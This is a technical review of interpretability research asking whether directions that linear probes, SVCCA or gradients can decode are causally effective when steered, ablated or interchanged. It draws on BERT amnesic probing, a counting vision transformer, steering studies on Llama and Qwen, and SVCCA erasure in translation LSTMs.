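# Are decodable features causally effective? Comparing directions from SVCCA, linear probes and gradients for intervening on neural networks

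## What is the difference between reading a feature and changing it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns features, which are properties of the input that show up in the numbers the network computes along the way, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, a statement is true, or a photograph contains a dog. Reading a feature from those numbers is often easy and takes only a weighted sum. But the network doesn't necessarily rely on that same weighted sum, so altering it sometimes changes what the network does as intended, but quite often has no effect or breaks something else.

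The weights can come from several methods. SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis, finds patterns that two networks share. Linear classifiers, known as probes, learn their weights from labelled examples. Gradient methods start at the network's output and calculate which internal changes would affect it most. No study seems to have run all three on the same network with the same target, so a comparison has to draw on studies that each cover part of it.

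### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector of numbers and produces another. The vector a layer produces for one input is its activation, h. (A language model has one such vector per layer for every token, a word or piece of a word.) Each entry hᵢ is a neuron. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space, and the reading of h along v is the dot product v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … A neuron is the special case where v has a 1 in one entry and 0 in the rest.

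Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that the properties people care about are often spread across many neurons. This is a reason to consider directions that combine neurons, although it makes the search much harder. One can test neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions, so some method has to propose candidates.

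The activations from many inputs form a cloud of points centred on their mean μ. The variance along a direction v is the average of (v·(h − μ))², which is large if the cloud is long in that direction and zero if it is flat. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they rise and fall together. If Σ is the matrix of all the covariances, the variance along any direction v is vᵀΣv.

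A linear probe is a small model that predicts a property from the activation h using ŷ = g(w·h + b), where g turns a number into a prediction. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and test the probe on new ones. If the predictions are good, the property is decodable, and w, scaled to length 1, is a direction.

None of these quantities depends on the layers after h, so deleting those layers would leave the mean, the covariances and the probe unchanged. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a probe can succeed simply by reading information that is left over from an earlier step and that later computation does not use.

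*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on new inputs like those it was trained on. The property is strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after the experimenter changes the factors on which the property depends. A probe that relies on something merely correlated with the property should pass the weak test but fail the strong one. Even passing the strong test does not show that the model's actions depend on the signal.

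### Four ways to intervene

To find that out, one has to change h. An intervention stops the run at some layer, alters the activation and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Its causal effect is the change in a chosen output score, for instance the gap between the scores of two possible answers. Four kinds of intervention cover nearly everything that follows:

- Ablating a neuron: hᵢ ← c, with the other entries left alone. The constant c is usually 0 or the neuron's mean.
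- Projecting out a direction: h ← h − (v·h)v. Afterwards the reading along v is 0 for every input.
- Steering: h ← h + αv. The number α is the dose, and its sign says which way to push.
- Interchange: h_B ← h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v. The run on input B gets the reading along v that input A produced, and keeps everything else.

The choice of constant in an ablation matters, and the mean is a milder choice than zero. Zero has no special meaning for a neuron whose normal value is far from zero, as Mueller and colleagues note, so setting it there can give later layers inputs that never occur in ordinary use. A drop in performance may then be due mostly to the unusual activation rather than the lost information.

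A common steering direction is the difference in means, which is the average activation with a property minus the average without it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation at a lower level of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale of cognitive demand, from the average at the top level. It then adds a multiple of the result to the activations while the model runs.

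*RAVEL* (2024), by Huang, Wu and colleagues, contains a simple example of interchange. An experimenter gives a language model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the reading along v with the one from the prompt "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", that is evidence that v carries the continent. Other names for this operation include activation patching, causal tracing and resample ablation, which Heimersheim and Nanda list in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some authors also use "activation patch" for ablations.

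### Decodable, sufficient, necessary, specific

These tools distinguish three claims that people often confuse. The property is decodable if a probe predicts it from h. The direction is sufficient if changing h along it, by steering or interchange, changes the behaviour in the intended way. The direction is necessary if removing it weakens or eliminates the behaviour.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what each method could establish. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This figure depends on assigning a causal strength to verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of imprecise wording than of wrong results.

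Part of a network can be sufficient to change a decision without being necessary for it, usually because of redundancy. If several parts each carry enough signal to settle the decision, an interchange on any one of them flips it, but removing any one changes nothing because the others remain. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model, in which one quantity governs the effect of patching and another the effect of ablation, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. If behaviour survives the removal of a direction, the network may still normally use that direction and have a backup that covers its loss.

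Not everyone uses "necessary" and "sufficient" in the same way. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient when the behaviour occurs with only that component active, which is a stricter requirement than intervening on it having an effect. They test necessity by ablation, but Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average drop over many prompts cannot establish without a model of what stays fixed. The looser senses are good enough for comparing directions, as long as "sufficient" isn't taken to mean "the only mechanism". Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that works a "control handle". It may mix several concepts, and it need not match any variable in the network's own computation.

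An intervention should also be specific, meaning that it changes the intended property and nothing else. Without this requirement, sufficiency is easy to show, since a large enough change along many directions will alter the output, if only by turning it into nonsense. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts. When a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a prop knife for a play, is steered to refuse less, general specificity means that it stays fluent and competent at unrelated tasks. Control specificity means that it still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it still refuses them when an attacker disguises them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

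Huang and colleagues measure specificity with two scores. The Cause score is the share of interchanges that give the target attribute the value it has for the other input. The Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. For example, after the continent swap, a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should still yield French. They average the two scores, so a direction must do both to score high. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) checks the altered activation itself, using separately trained probes to measure how fully an edit changed the target property and how much it disturbed another. Every method it tested in BERT, an older language model, showed a tradeoff between changing the target property fully and leaving the other intact. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering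 one behaviour shifts others systematically but very unevenly.

### A network of three neurons

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to check all this by hand. Its input is a single number x, which we take to be +1 when some property is present and −1 when it is absent. The hidden layer has three neurons with activations h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x.

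Neuron h₁ copies the property perfectly, so a probe on it makes no errors. But its outgoing weight is zero, so ablating it, adding a thousand to it or swapping in its value from another input does not change the output. Neuron h₃ has the same activations as h₁, but the output depends on h₃ alone. No probe could tell the two apart from their activations, because they differ only in the weights that come after them.

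Neuron h₂, by contrast, is 0 for every input, so nothing can be decoded from it, but adding α to it changes the output by 2α. The table gives the results for each neuron and for the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally.

| Direction | Decodes the property? | Output after steering by α | Output after projecting out | Output after interchange from input x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | x | x | x |
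| h₂ | no | x + 2α | x | x |
| h₃ | yes | x + α | 0 | x′ |
| (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | yes | x + √2·α | 0 | x′ |

Makelov and colleagues built the example to show the case in the last row. The mix combines h₁, which has no influence on the output, with h₂, which carries no information, yet it passes every test in the table as well as h₃ does. In an interchange, the difference in h₁ between the two inputs sets the size of the change along the mix, and part of that change falls on h₂, which affects the output. An interchange can therefore create an activation that no input produces, even though it uses values from real inputs. One way to detect this is to remove the part of the direction that has no outgoing weight and repeat the interchange. Here that leaves only h₂, and the effect vanishes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in a network this simple the distinction is partly a matter of coordinates,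 since rotating the hidden layer lets the mix and h₃ swap roles. They argue that this objection does not apply to real models, where the parts are physically separate components.

The case of h₁ probably has a counterpart in a much larger setting. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovers a yes-or-no truth label from a model's activations with a score of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction at small doses, with 1,000 episodes per condition, did not change the rate of truthful answers in two of the set-ups. A push of fixed sign might have helped on some trials and hurt on others, so that the effects cancelled. The experimenters therefore reran the test with the sign taken from the correct label, but this ruled out cancellation for only one of the two label values. The result shows a perfect readout with no detectable effect at those doses, but it is less conclusive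 than the zero weight in the toy network.

### Where directions come from

One way to find directions is SVCCA, which compares two networks' activations on the same inputs. It keeps the high-variance directions of each network, then finds the pairs of directions, one from each network, whose readings correlate most. For the three-neuron network, it could return only an equal mix of h₁ and h₃, because all the activations lie on that line.

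We can also get a direction from examples labeled as having the property or not, using either the weights of a probe or the difference in means. In the three-neuron network, the difference in means is (2, 0, 2), which again gives the idle copy as much weight as the working one.

The remaining way to find a direction is to use the network's own output. The output gradient consists of the derivatives of an output score with respect to each neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a direction until interchanges along it produce the intended output. In this example, the gradient is (0, 2, 1). It correctly gives no weight to the idle copy, but it gives the neuron that no input changes twice as much weight as the neuron that carries the signal.

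## Can a network ignore what a probe can read, or use what a probe cannot?

The three-neuron network was built so that h₁ was perfectly decodable but had no influence on the output, while h₂ influenced the output but had nothing to decode. Trained networks seem to have both mismatches too, but the evidence is harder to interpret because they have too many weights after the activation to trace every path by hand.

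### Deleting grammar from BERT

The best-known early test used BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Probes easily read grammatical properties from its activations. To test whether BERT uses these properties to choose words, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) deleted them one at a time and checked whether the word predictions got worse.

Deleting a property usually takes more than one projection, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. The researchers therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until the newest classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. A classifier for a property with 41 possible values has 41 weight vectors, so a single round can delete up to 41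 directions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (best constant guess) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
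| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but deleting this information did no damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was only about 0.09.

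The large drops in the upper rows now look less convincing. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties, and for two of them random deletion hurt more than INLP. The paper also tested two gentler methods that delete about one direction per class. For fine parts of speech, word accuracy fell to 65% with one method and 71% with the other, while random deletions of the same size left it near 94%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12% suggested. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the gentler methods, had already found milder effects in BERT.

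The result for phrase boundaries is more reliable, because INLP tends to delete too much, and even so the deletion did not hurt BERT's predictions. But the test was narrow. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and the deletion came after the last layer, so it could affect only the step from activation to word. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Deletions in the middle layers did the most harm. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in those layers, with the information that remains in the last layer no longer needed.

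### A vision transformer that counts

Such leftovers are easier to see in a small vision model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model splits the image into square patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a token called CLS, which a final classifier uses to predict the count. After training, the model counted one to ten shapes without error on both training and test images.

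Huang and Chang interchanged a token's whole activation rather than one direction. Suppose one image contains shapes A and B, and another contains only A. In the middle layers, copying A's token from one run into the other changed the model's count to match the image the token came from, even though both images contain A. The token evidently carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes recovered the total count poorly from object tokens in those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the token no longer had any effect.

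The CLS token showed a similar lag. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still writing to CLS, which would dilute whatever the swap put there.

The classifier reads only CLS, so after the last layer an object token, like h₁, has no route to the output. Slightly earlier, there is a route through attention, which moves information between tokens, but CLS apparently no longer gets the count from the object tokens.

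The middle-layer object tokens are weaker evidence that a network can use what a probe cannot read. The probes were trained on about 750 images, and each activation had 768 numbers, so more data might have helped them. Copying a whole activation also moves information in every form, including forms that a linear probe would miss. The information was also rough, since the count rose to two but never to three when Huang and Chang copied a token from an image with three shapes into a run on an image with one.

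### Overthinking that steering did not fix

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to repair a model's mistakes, which is harder than transplanting an answer. Liu studied overthinking in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on multiple-choice medical questions. Liu sampled ten written-out solutions per question and counted a long wrong solution as overthinking if at least six of the ten were right. In these cases, the model could evidently answer the question but had reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

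A probe on the last token of the finished solution distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". It caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 62.3%; the paper's abstract mistakenly calls the 71.6% figure balanced. A separate probe did better at telling overthinking from correct solutions, scoring 81.5%.

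Liu then tried to use the signal to correct the model as it wrote, with five families of fixed linear steering:

- differences in means between correct and incorrect solutions
- the weights of a probe
- differences in means applied at several layers at once
- differences in means taken from the end of the prompt
- vectors confined to a subspace of up to five directions

None of the 29 configurations, tested on up to 1,273 questions, reliably improved accuracy. Steering with vectors for particular error types changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along the direction that all the error types share lowered it by 12.1 points. The steering was strong enough to change 38–56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but these changes did not make the model more accurate.

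Projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. (The abstract calls this method LEACE, but it was a plain projection along the difference in means. A variant that adjusted for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.) If the direction were unused, like h₁, removing it should not have affected accuracy. About 88% of the overthinking vector, by squared length, lies along the direction common to all errors. The overthinking direction may overlap with computation that the model needs for answering, or it may be part of that computation. Liu's data are consistent with both explanations.

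Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found similar entanglement in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, two models that both interpret and generate images. Probes detected spatial information in the pathway for interpreting images, but deleting that pathway's direction did broad damage. Deleting the direction from the generation pathway mostly hurt spatial reasoning, even on text-only tasks.

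### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mostly found answers that one could steer towards but not read, the reverse of what Nadaf had expected. The study used function vectors, which represent a task as a difference in mean activations. For naming capitals, Nadaf subtracted a model's average activation on prompts without worked examples from its average on prompts with them. Steering with the resulting vector can make the model do the task without examples. The study covered 12 tasks, from antonyms to spelling words backwards, and six models with seven to nine billion parameters each.

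The decoder was the logit lens, which sends an activation from a middle layer straight to the model's output layer and ranks the resulting words. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if the correct word ranked in the top ten in more than 10% of examples at the best layer, and a task as steerable if steering gave the right answer more than 10% of the time.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable, and 1 was neither. For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens decoded the answer in under 6% of cases.

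Some of this gap is due to the lens. Nadaf also trained small nonlinear probes, which recovered the answer in five of the ten steerable-only cases, and control probes on randomly shuffled labels. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, for example, the lens recovered the first letter of a word 8% of the time, compared with 91% for the nonlinear probe and 35% for the control.

The five remaining cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Three concern the colours of objects, where there are only about eight possible answers. A top-ten list can hold all of them, and the control probes scored higher than the real ones, so the test could not have succeeded. A fourth concerns synonyms, where the probe's failure is not very informative, because in base Llama the same kind of probe recovered only 6% of past tenses while the logit lens recovered 68%. The fifth concerns first letters in base Llama,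 where steering reached 46% and the trained probe barely beat its control. Nadaf's study gives good evidence that steering can work where the logit lens fails, but very little evidence that it works where every decoder would fail.

The figure of three in 72 also does not show that networks rarely ignore readable information. Steering passed its 10% threshold in 68 of the 72 combinations, so at most four could have been decodable without being steerable. Two of the three that were involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, which Nadaf scored as a choice between positive and negative, so guessing alone would meet the threshold for decodability.

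### Why the last two studies seem to disagree

Liu found a readable signal that could not be used for steering, while Nadaf steered successfully even though the answer was not readable. But they tested rather different things.

| | Liu | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Trained linear probe | Logit lens, with no training |
| What it looks for | A type of error, once the solution is finished | The correct answer, before any steering |
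| Intervention | A fixed vector meant to repair reasoning | A vector that switches on a task |
| Standard for success | Higher accuracy than without steering | More than 10% correct |

The choice of decoder explains part of the disagreement. Liu also applied the logit lens to the overthinking direction, which classified solutions with 58.6% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the probe. Judged by a decoder like Nadaf's, overthinking would be barely readable as well as hard to steer.

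The targets differ even more. Nadaf uses the lens to look for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas the function vector encodes something closer to the instruction "name the capital". The instruction is readable along the vector, at least weakly, by construction. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without worked examples, and v is their difference scaled to length 1, the average readings along v differ by v·(μ₁ − μ₀) = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, which is positive. The later layers then have to turn the instruction into an answer, so "Paris" need not be present before then. Consistent with this, the vectors often worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones.

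The interventions were also tested on tasks of very different difficulty. Function vectors mostly trigger abilities the model already has. Across Nadaf's models, steering accuracy correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with accuracy on the same tasks without examples or steering. Repairing a chain of reasoning probably requires different changes at different steps, but a fixed vector makes the same change every time. Liu's probe barely detected overthinking at the end of the prompt (54.4%, where chance is 50%), so most of the signal appears only as the model writes.

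Whether a decodable direction can control a model's output also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applied one method to four models and in all four could decode relations such as which category a word belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, however, the resulting directions gave only weak control over the model's words.

### What a failed steering attempt proves

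When steering fails, we can directly conclude only that a particular vector, at particular layers and doses, did not produce the intended change. Even that requires evidence that the set-up works. Liu tested this by using the same code to steer refusals, which rose from 4 to 9 in 50 borderline prompts. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), Han, Kim and Jeon drew no conclusion from their steering results because the set-up failed their check.

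The experiment must also be large enough to detect an effect that matters. Each of Liu's tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting an effect of the size in question, so a nonsignificant result means little on its own. An equivalence test is more informative because it checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen margin. For the vectors specific to error types, Liu could rule out changes larger than 2.5 points in either direction. The paper also puts the chance of all 29 configurations landing near zero, if the true effect were that large, at less than 10⁻¹⁵. That figure seems much too low, since the configurations share test questions and often use related vectors.

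The vector may also represent something other than its label. For instance, a probe for part of speech can rely on word frequency, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Han and colleagues found a subtler case in the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a probe for the model's final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. The final-answer probe reached 86% one token before the model wrote that answer. Such a probe might be detecting the next word rather than a decision, and there would then be little reason to expect that pushing activations along its direction would change the decision. In a different set-up with Qwen3-8B, however, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate.

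Even with the right label, another direction might work better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best probe direction was not the best for steering, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports larger effects from features that the output gradient also picks out. The correction may also need to vary with the activation. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to adjust each activation according to its current value, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This fixed 140 wrong answers but made 104 right ones wrong. The gain was small, but it means the failure of 29 fixed vectors didn't rule out every intervention at that layer.

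In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) show how much the conclusion can depend on the intervention. They asked models yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 97% of the time, while the models gave it 35–53% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing along the relevant direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But projecting out the same direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for its reversed version, in which cause and effect trade places. Projecting out a random direction removed almost none of it. Someone who only tried pushing might have concluded that the model ignores this direction.

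Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question, which corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong. But they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where copying the whole activation is close to copying the other question's answer.

A failed interchange of a whole activation is much stronger evidence than a failed push, because an interchange changes every direction at once. It could still fail because separate effects cancel or because another token holds a backup copy. Neither possibility matters for the object tokens at the end of the counting model, because no path leads from them to the output.

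## How does SVCCA find directions, and what happens when they are removed?

In the previous section, researchers first chose a property or task, then looked for a matching direction. SVCCA doesn't require that choice. It compares two networks that do the same job and finds patterns both have learned, which may be the ones the job requires. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, designed it to compare networks, for example to see which layers settle first during training (mostly those nearest the input). The method also returns directions, which other researchers soon tried removing.

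### The algorithm

To apply SVCCA, we run both networks on the same n inputs and put the activations of one layer from each into matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The variance along the i-th is sᵢ²/n, where sᵢ is the i-th singular value. Keep the first k directions, enough to hold 99% of the variance, and replace X with the readings along them, X′ = XV_k. Do the same for Y.
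3. Whiten the readings, which means rescaling them so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. This amounts to multiplying by Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X′.
4. Compute M = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), where Σ_XY contains the covariances between the two networks' readings. The singular value decomposition of M gives pairs of unit vectors uᵢ and tᵢ, with singular values ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … between 0 and 1.
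5. Map the vectors back to the original neurons. For the first network, the weights are aᵢ = V_k Σ_XX^(−1/2) uᵢ.

Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for weights a and b that maximise the correlation between a reading of one network and a reading of the other:

ρ = aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b)

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) shows why whitening solves this. Substituting a = Σ_XX^(−1/2)u and b = Σ_YY^(−1/2)t turns the fraction into uᵀMt, where u and t have length 1. The first singular vectors of M maximize this value, and each later pair maximizes it among directions whose readings are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The ρᵢ are called canonical correlations, and their average is the SVCCA similarity of the two layers.

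We can also treat each neuron as a list of its values on the n inputs, so that the neurons of a layer span a subspace. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the canonical correlations as the cosines of the angles between the two layers' subspaces. A cosine of 1 means that the layers share a pattern exactly. However, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CCA cannot measure meaningful similarity when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 400 inputs and 500 neurons in each layer, for example, both layers would normally fill the whole space, and every canonical correlation would be 1 even if the networks had nothing in common. Dropping the low-variance directions first reduces this problem.

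The 99% rule in step 2 is ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to variance, which is a sum of squared singular values, but the appendix adds up the singular values themselves. The choice can change the result. Suppose one network has two neurons with activations (10p, q) and the other has (q, 10r), where p, q and r are unrelated signals with variance 1. Plain CCA finds the shared signal q with a correlation of 1. But in each network the other signal accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so under the main text's rule SVCCA discards q from both networks and gives a correlation of 0. Under the appendix's rule, the larger signal accounts for only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps q and finds the correlation of 1.

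### What a correlation leaves out

If we multiply a neuron's activations by a nonzero constant c and divide its weight in a by c, the reading a·h stays the same for every input. The set of available readings therefore doesn't change, and neither do the canonical correlations. The same is true for any invertible matrix A, since replacing X with XA and a with A⁻¹a gives the same readings.

The next layer can also compensate for an invertible linear transformation A of its input. If it computes σ(XW + β), then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives the same output, as Kornblith and colleagues explain. Raghu and colleagues considered it a strength that CCA treats two such networks as identical. Kornblith and colleagues object that scale carries information, because networks trained from different starting points develop similar high-variance directions and training itself depends on scale.

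The three-neuron network from the first section illustrates the problem for interventions. Neuron h₃ has activation x and outgoing weight 1. If its activation were 10x and its outgoing weight 0.1, the network would compute the same function and have the same canonical correlations with any other network. But adding 1 to the neuron would change the output by 0.1 instead of 1.

Changing only the outgoing weight also doesn't change the correlations, as with the idle copy h₁, so a direction with a canonical correlation of 0.99 could have any effect on the output, or none.

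Unlike plain CCA, SVCCA depends on scale in its first step. Kornblith and colleagues note that a rescaling leaves SVCCA's result unchanged only if SVCCA keeps the same subspace afterwards. In the example with p, q and r, multiplying the q neurons by ten in both networks and dividing their outgoing weights by ten changes neither network's output. But under the main text's rule, SVCCA then keeps q, and the top correlation rises from 0 to 1. The scale that SVCCA responds to is therefore the wrong one for predicting effects, since a small activation with a large outgoing weight can matter as much as a large activation with a small one.

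Morcos and colleagues were concerned with a related weakness, which is that the average of the ρᵢ treats every pair of directions as equally important. They compared a layer during training with its final state and found that many of the correlations were still changing after the network's accuracy had levelled off. Those directions were probably noise. Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, gives each correlation a weight proportional to

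α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨zᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where zᵢ is the list of the i-th reading's values over all inputs and xⱼ is the corresponding list for neuron j. A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activity counts for more. This is a sensible correction when comparing networks, but the weights still come from the activations alone.

### Keeping only the top directions

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the directions SVCCA finds matter to the output. They trained two convolutional networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran SVCCA on matching layers. They then projected one layer's activations onto the top k directions, discarding the rest, and measured accuracy without retraining. For a layer with 512 neurons, keeping only the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all 512.

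Keeping individual neurons worked much worse than keeping SVCCA directions, whether the experimenters chose the neurons at random or took the most active ones. Even keeping 100 neurons, selected for their importance to the top SVCCA directions, gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 directions. The useful information was evidently spread over many neurons.

This is evidence that the top directions are jointly sufficient in the strict sense that the behaviour persists when the rest of the activation is removed. But it doesn't show how much of the result is due to SVCCA, because both baselines were sets of neurons. The natural comparison would be the 25 directions with the highest variance, which require only one network and an ordinary singular value decomposition. A layer near the output may not need many directions anyway, since there are only ten classes to distinguish. The test also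 provides little evidence about any single direction, because it always kept the top k together.

### Erasing directions from translation models

The opposite test is to delete the top directions and keep the rest. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, using 18 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. For each of five target languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish), they trained three models to translate from English, and they trained three more only to reproduce their English input. The three models in each group learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences from United Nations documents. The researchers studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence.

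They ranked neurons in three ways, all based on correlations with other models, and used SVCCA to rank directions. Then they ran the encoder, erased part of its activations for every word, and ran the decoder to produce a translation. They measured the damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. The table shows results for an English–Spanish model. The last two columns count how many of the top ten neurons or directions have more than half their variance explained by a word's position in the sentence and by which word it is, respectively.

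| Ranking | What ranks highly | BLEU lost by erasing from the top | Top ten: position | Top ten: word identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | A neuron that closely matches one in at least one other model | 15–20 for 50 neurons | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum correlation | A neuron with a good match in every other model | 15–20 for 50 neurons | 8 | 2 |
| Regression | A neuron that another model's whole layer predicts well | 15–20 for 50 neurons | 3 | 7 |
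| SVCCA | A direction with a high canonical correlation | 15 for 5 directions | 1 | 9 |

Erasing the 50 lowest-ranked neurons lowered the score by only 2 or 3 points, so the rankings clearly reflected some difference in importance. Erasing the top 50 SVCCA directions made the model translate poorly. The researchers also plotted results for French and Chinese using the maximum-correlation ranking, and erasing from the top again did more damage than erasing from the bottom.

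A second independently trained model may not be necessary. When Bau and colleagues compared the English–Spanish model with its own earlier checkpoints, 34 of the top 50 neurons were the same as in the ranking across models. The ranking may partly pick out neurons with a strong, simple signal that any comparison would find.

### How much did each erasure take away?

Erasing five SVCCA directions did about as much damage as erasing 50 neurons. Part of this apparent tenfold efficiency comes from the difference between erasing a direction and erasing a neuron.

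Suppose two neurons, h₁ and h₂, both have activation x, and the output is ½h₁ + ½h₂. Setting one neuron to zero removes one dimension and half of the layer's variance, leaving an output of x/2. Projecting out the direction (h₁ + h₂)/√2 also removes one dimension, but it removes all of the variance and leaves an output of 0.

Bau and colleagues erased directions by replacing the activations E with EC(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, where the columns of C are the canonical weight vectors they wanted to keep. This preserves the readings along those vectors and, because canonical readings are uncorrelated with one another, leaves no linear trace of the others in any neuron. Zeroing a neuron does not guarantee that its signal is removed, because other neurons may carry much of the same signal.

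A fairer comparison would count variance as well as dimensions. Removing a unit direction v removes a share of the variance equal to vᵀΣv divided by the sum of all the neurons' variances, where Σ is the covariance matrix of their activations. The shares for any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to 100%, so the average share in a layer of 500 neurons is 0.2%. Five average neurons would hold 1% of the variance and fifty would hold 10%. Five SVCCA directions could hold much less than 1% or nearly all of it, and Bau and colleagues do not report their share.

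The share was probably large. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained image networks agree on their highest-variance directions. If translation models do too, their top SVCCA directions may be largely the same as their highest-variance ones. Removing the five highest-variance directions from a layer would probably damage most networks, whatever method was used to find them.

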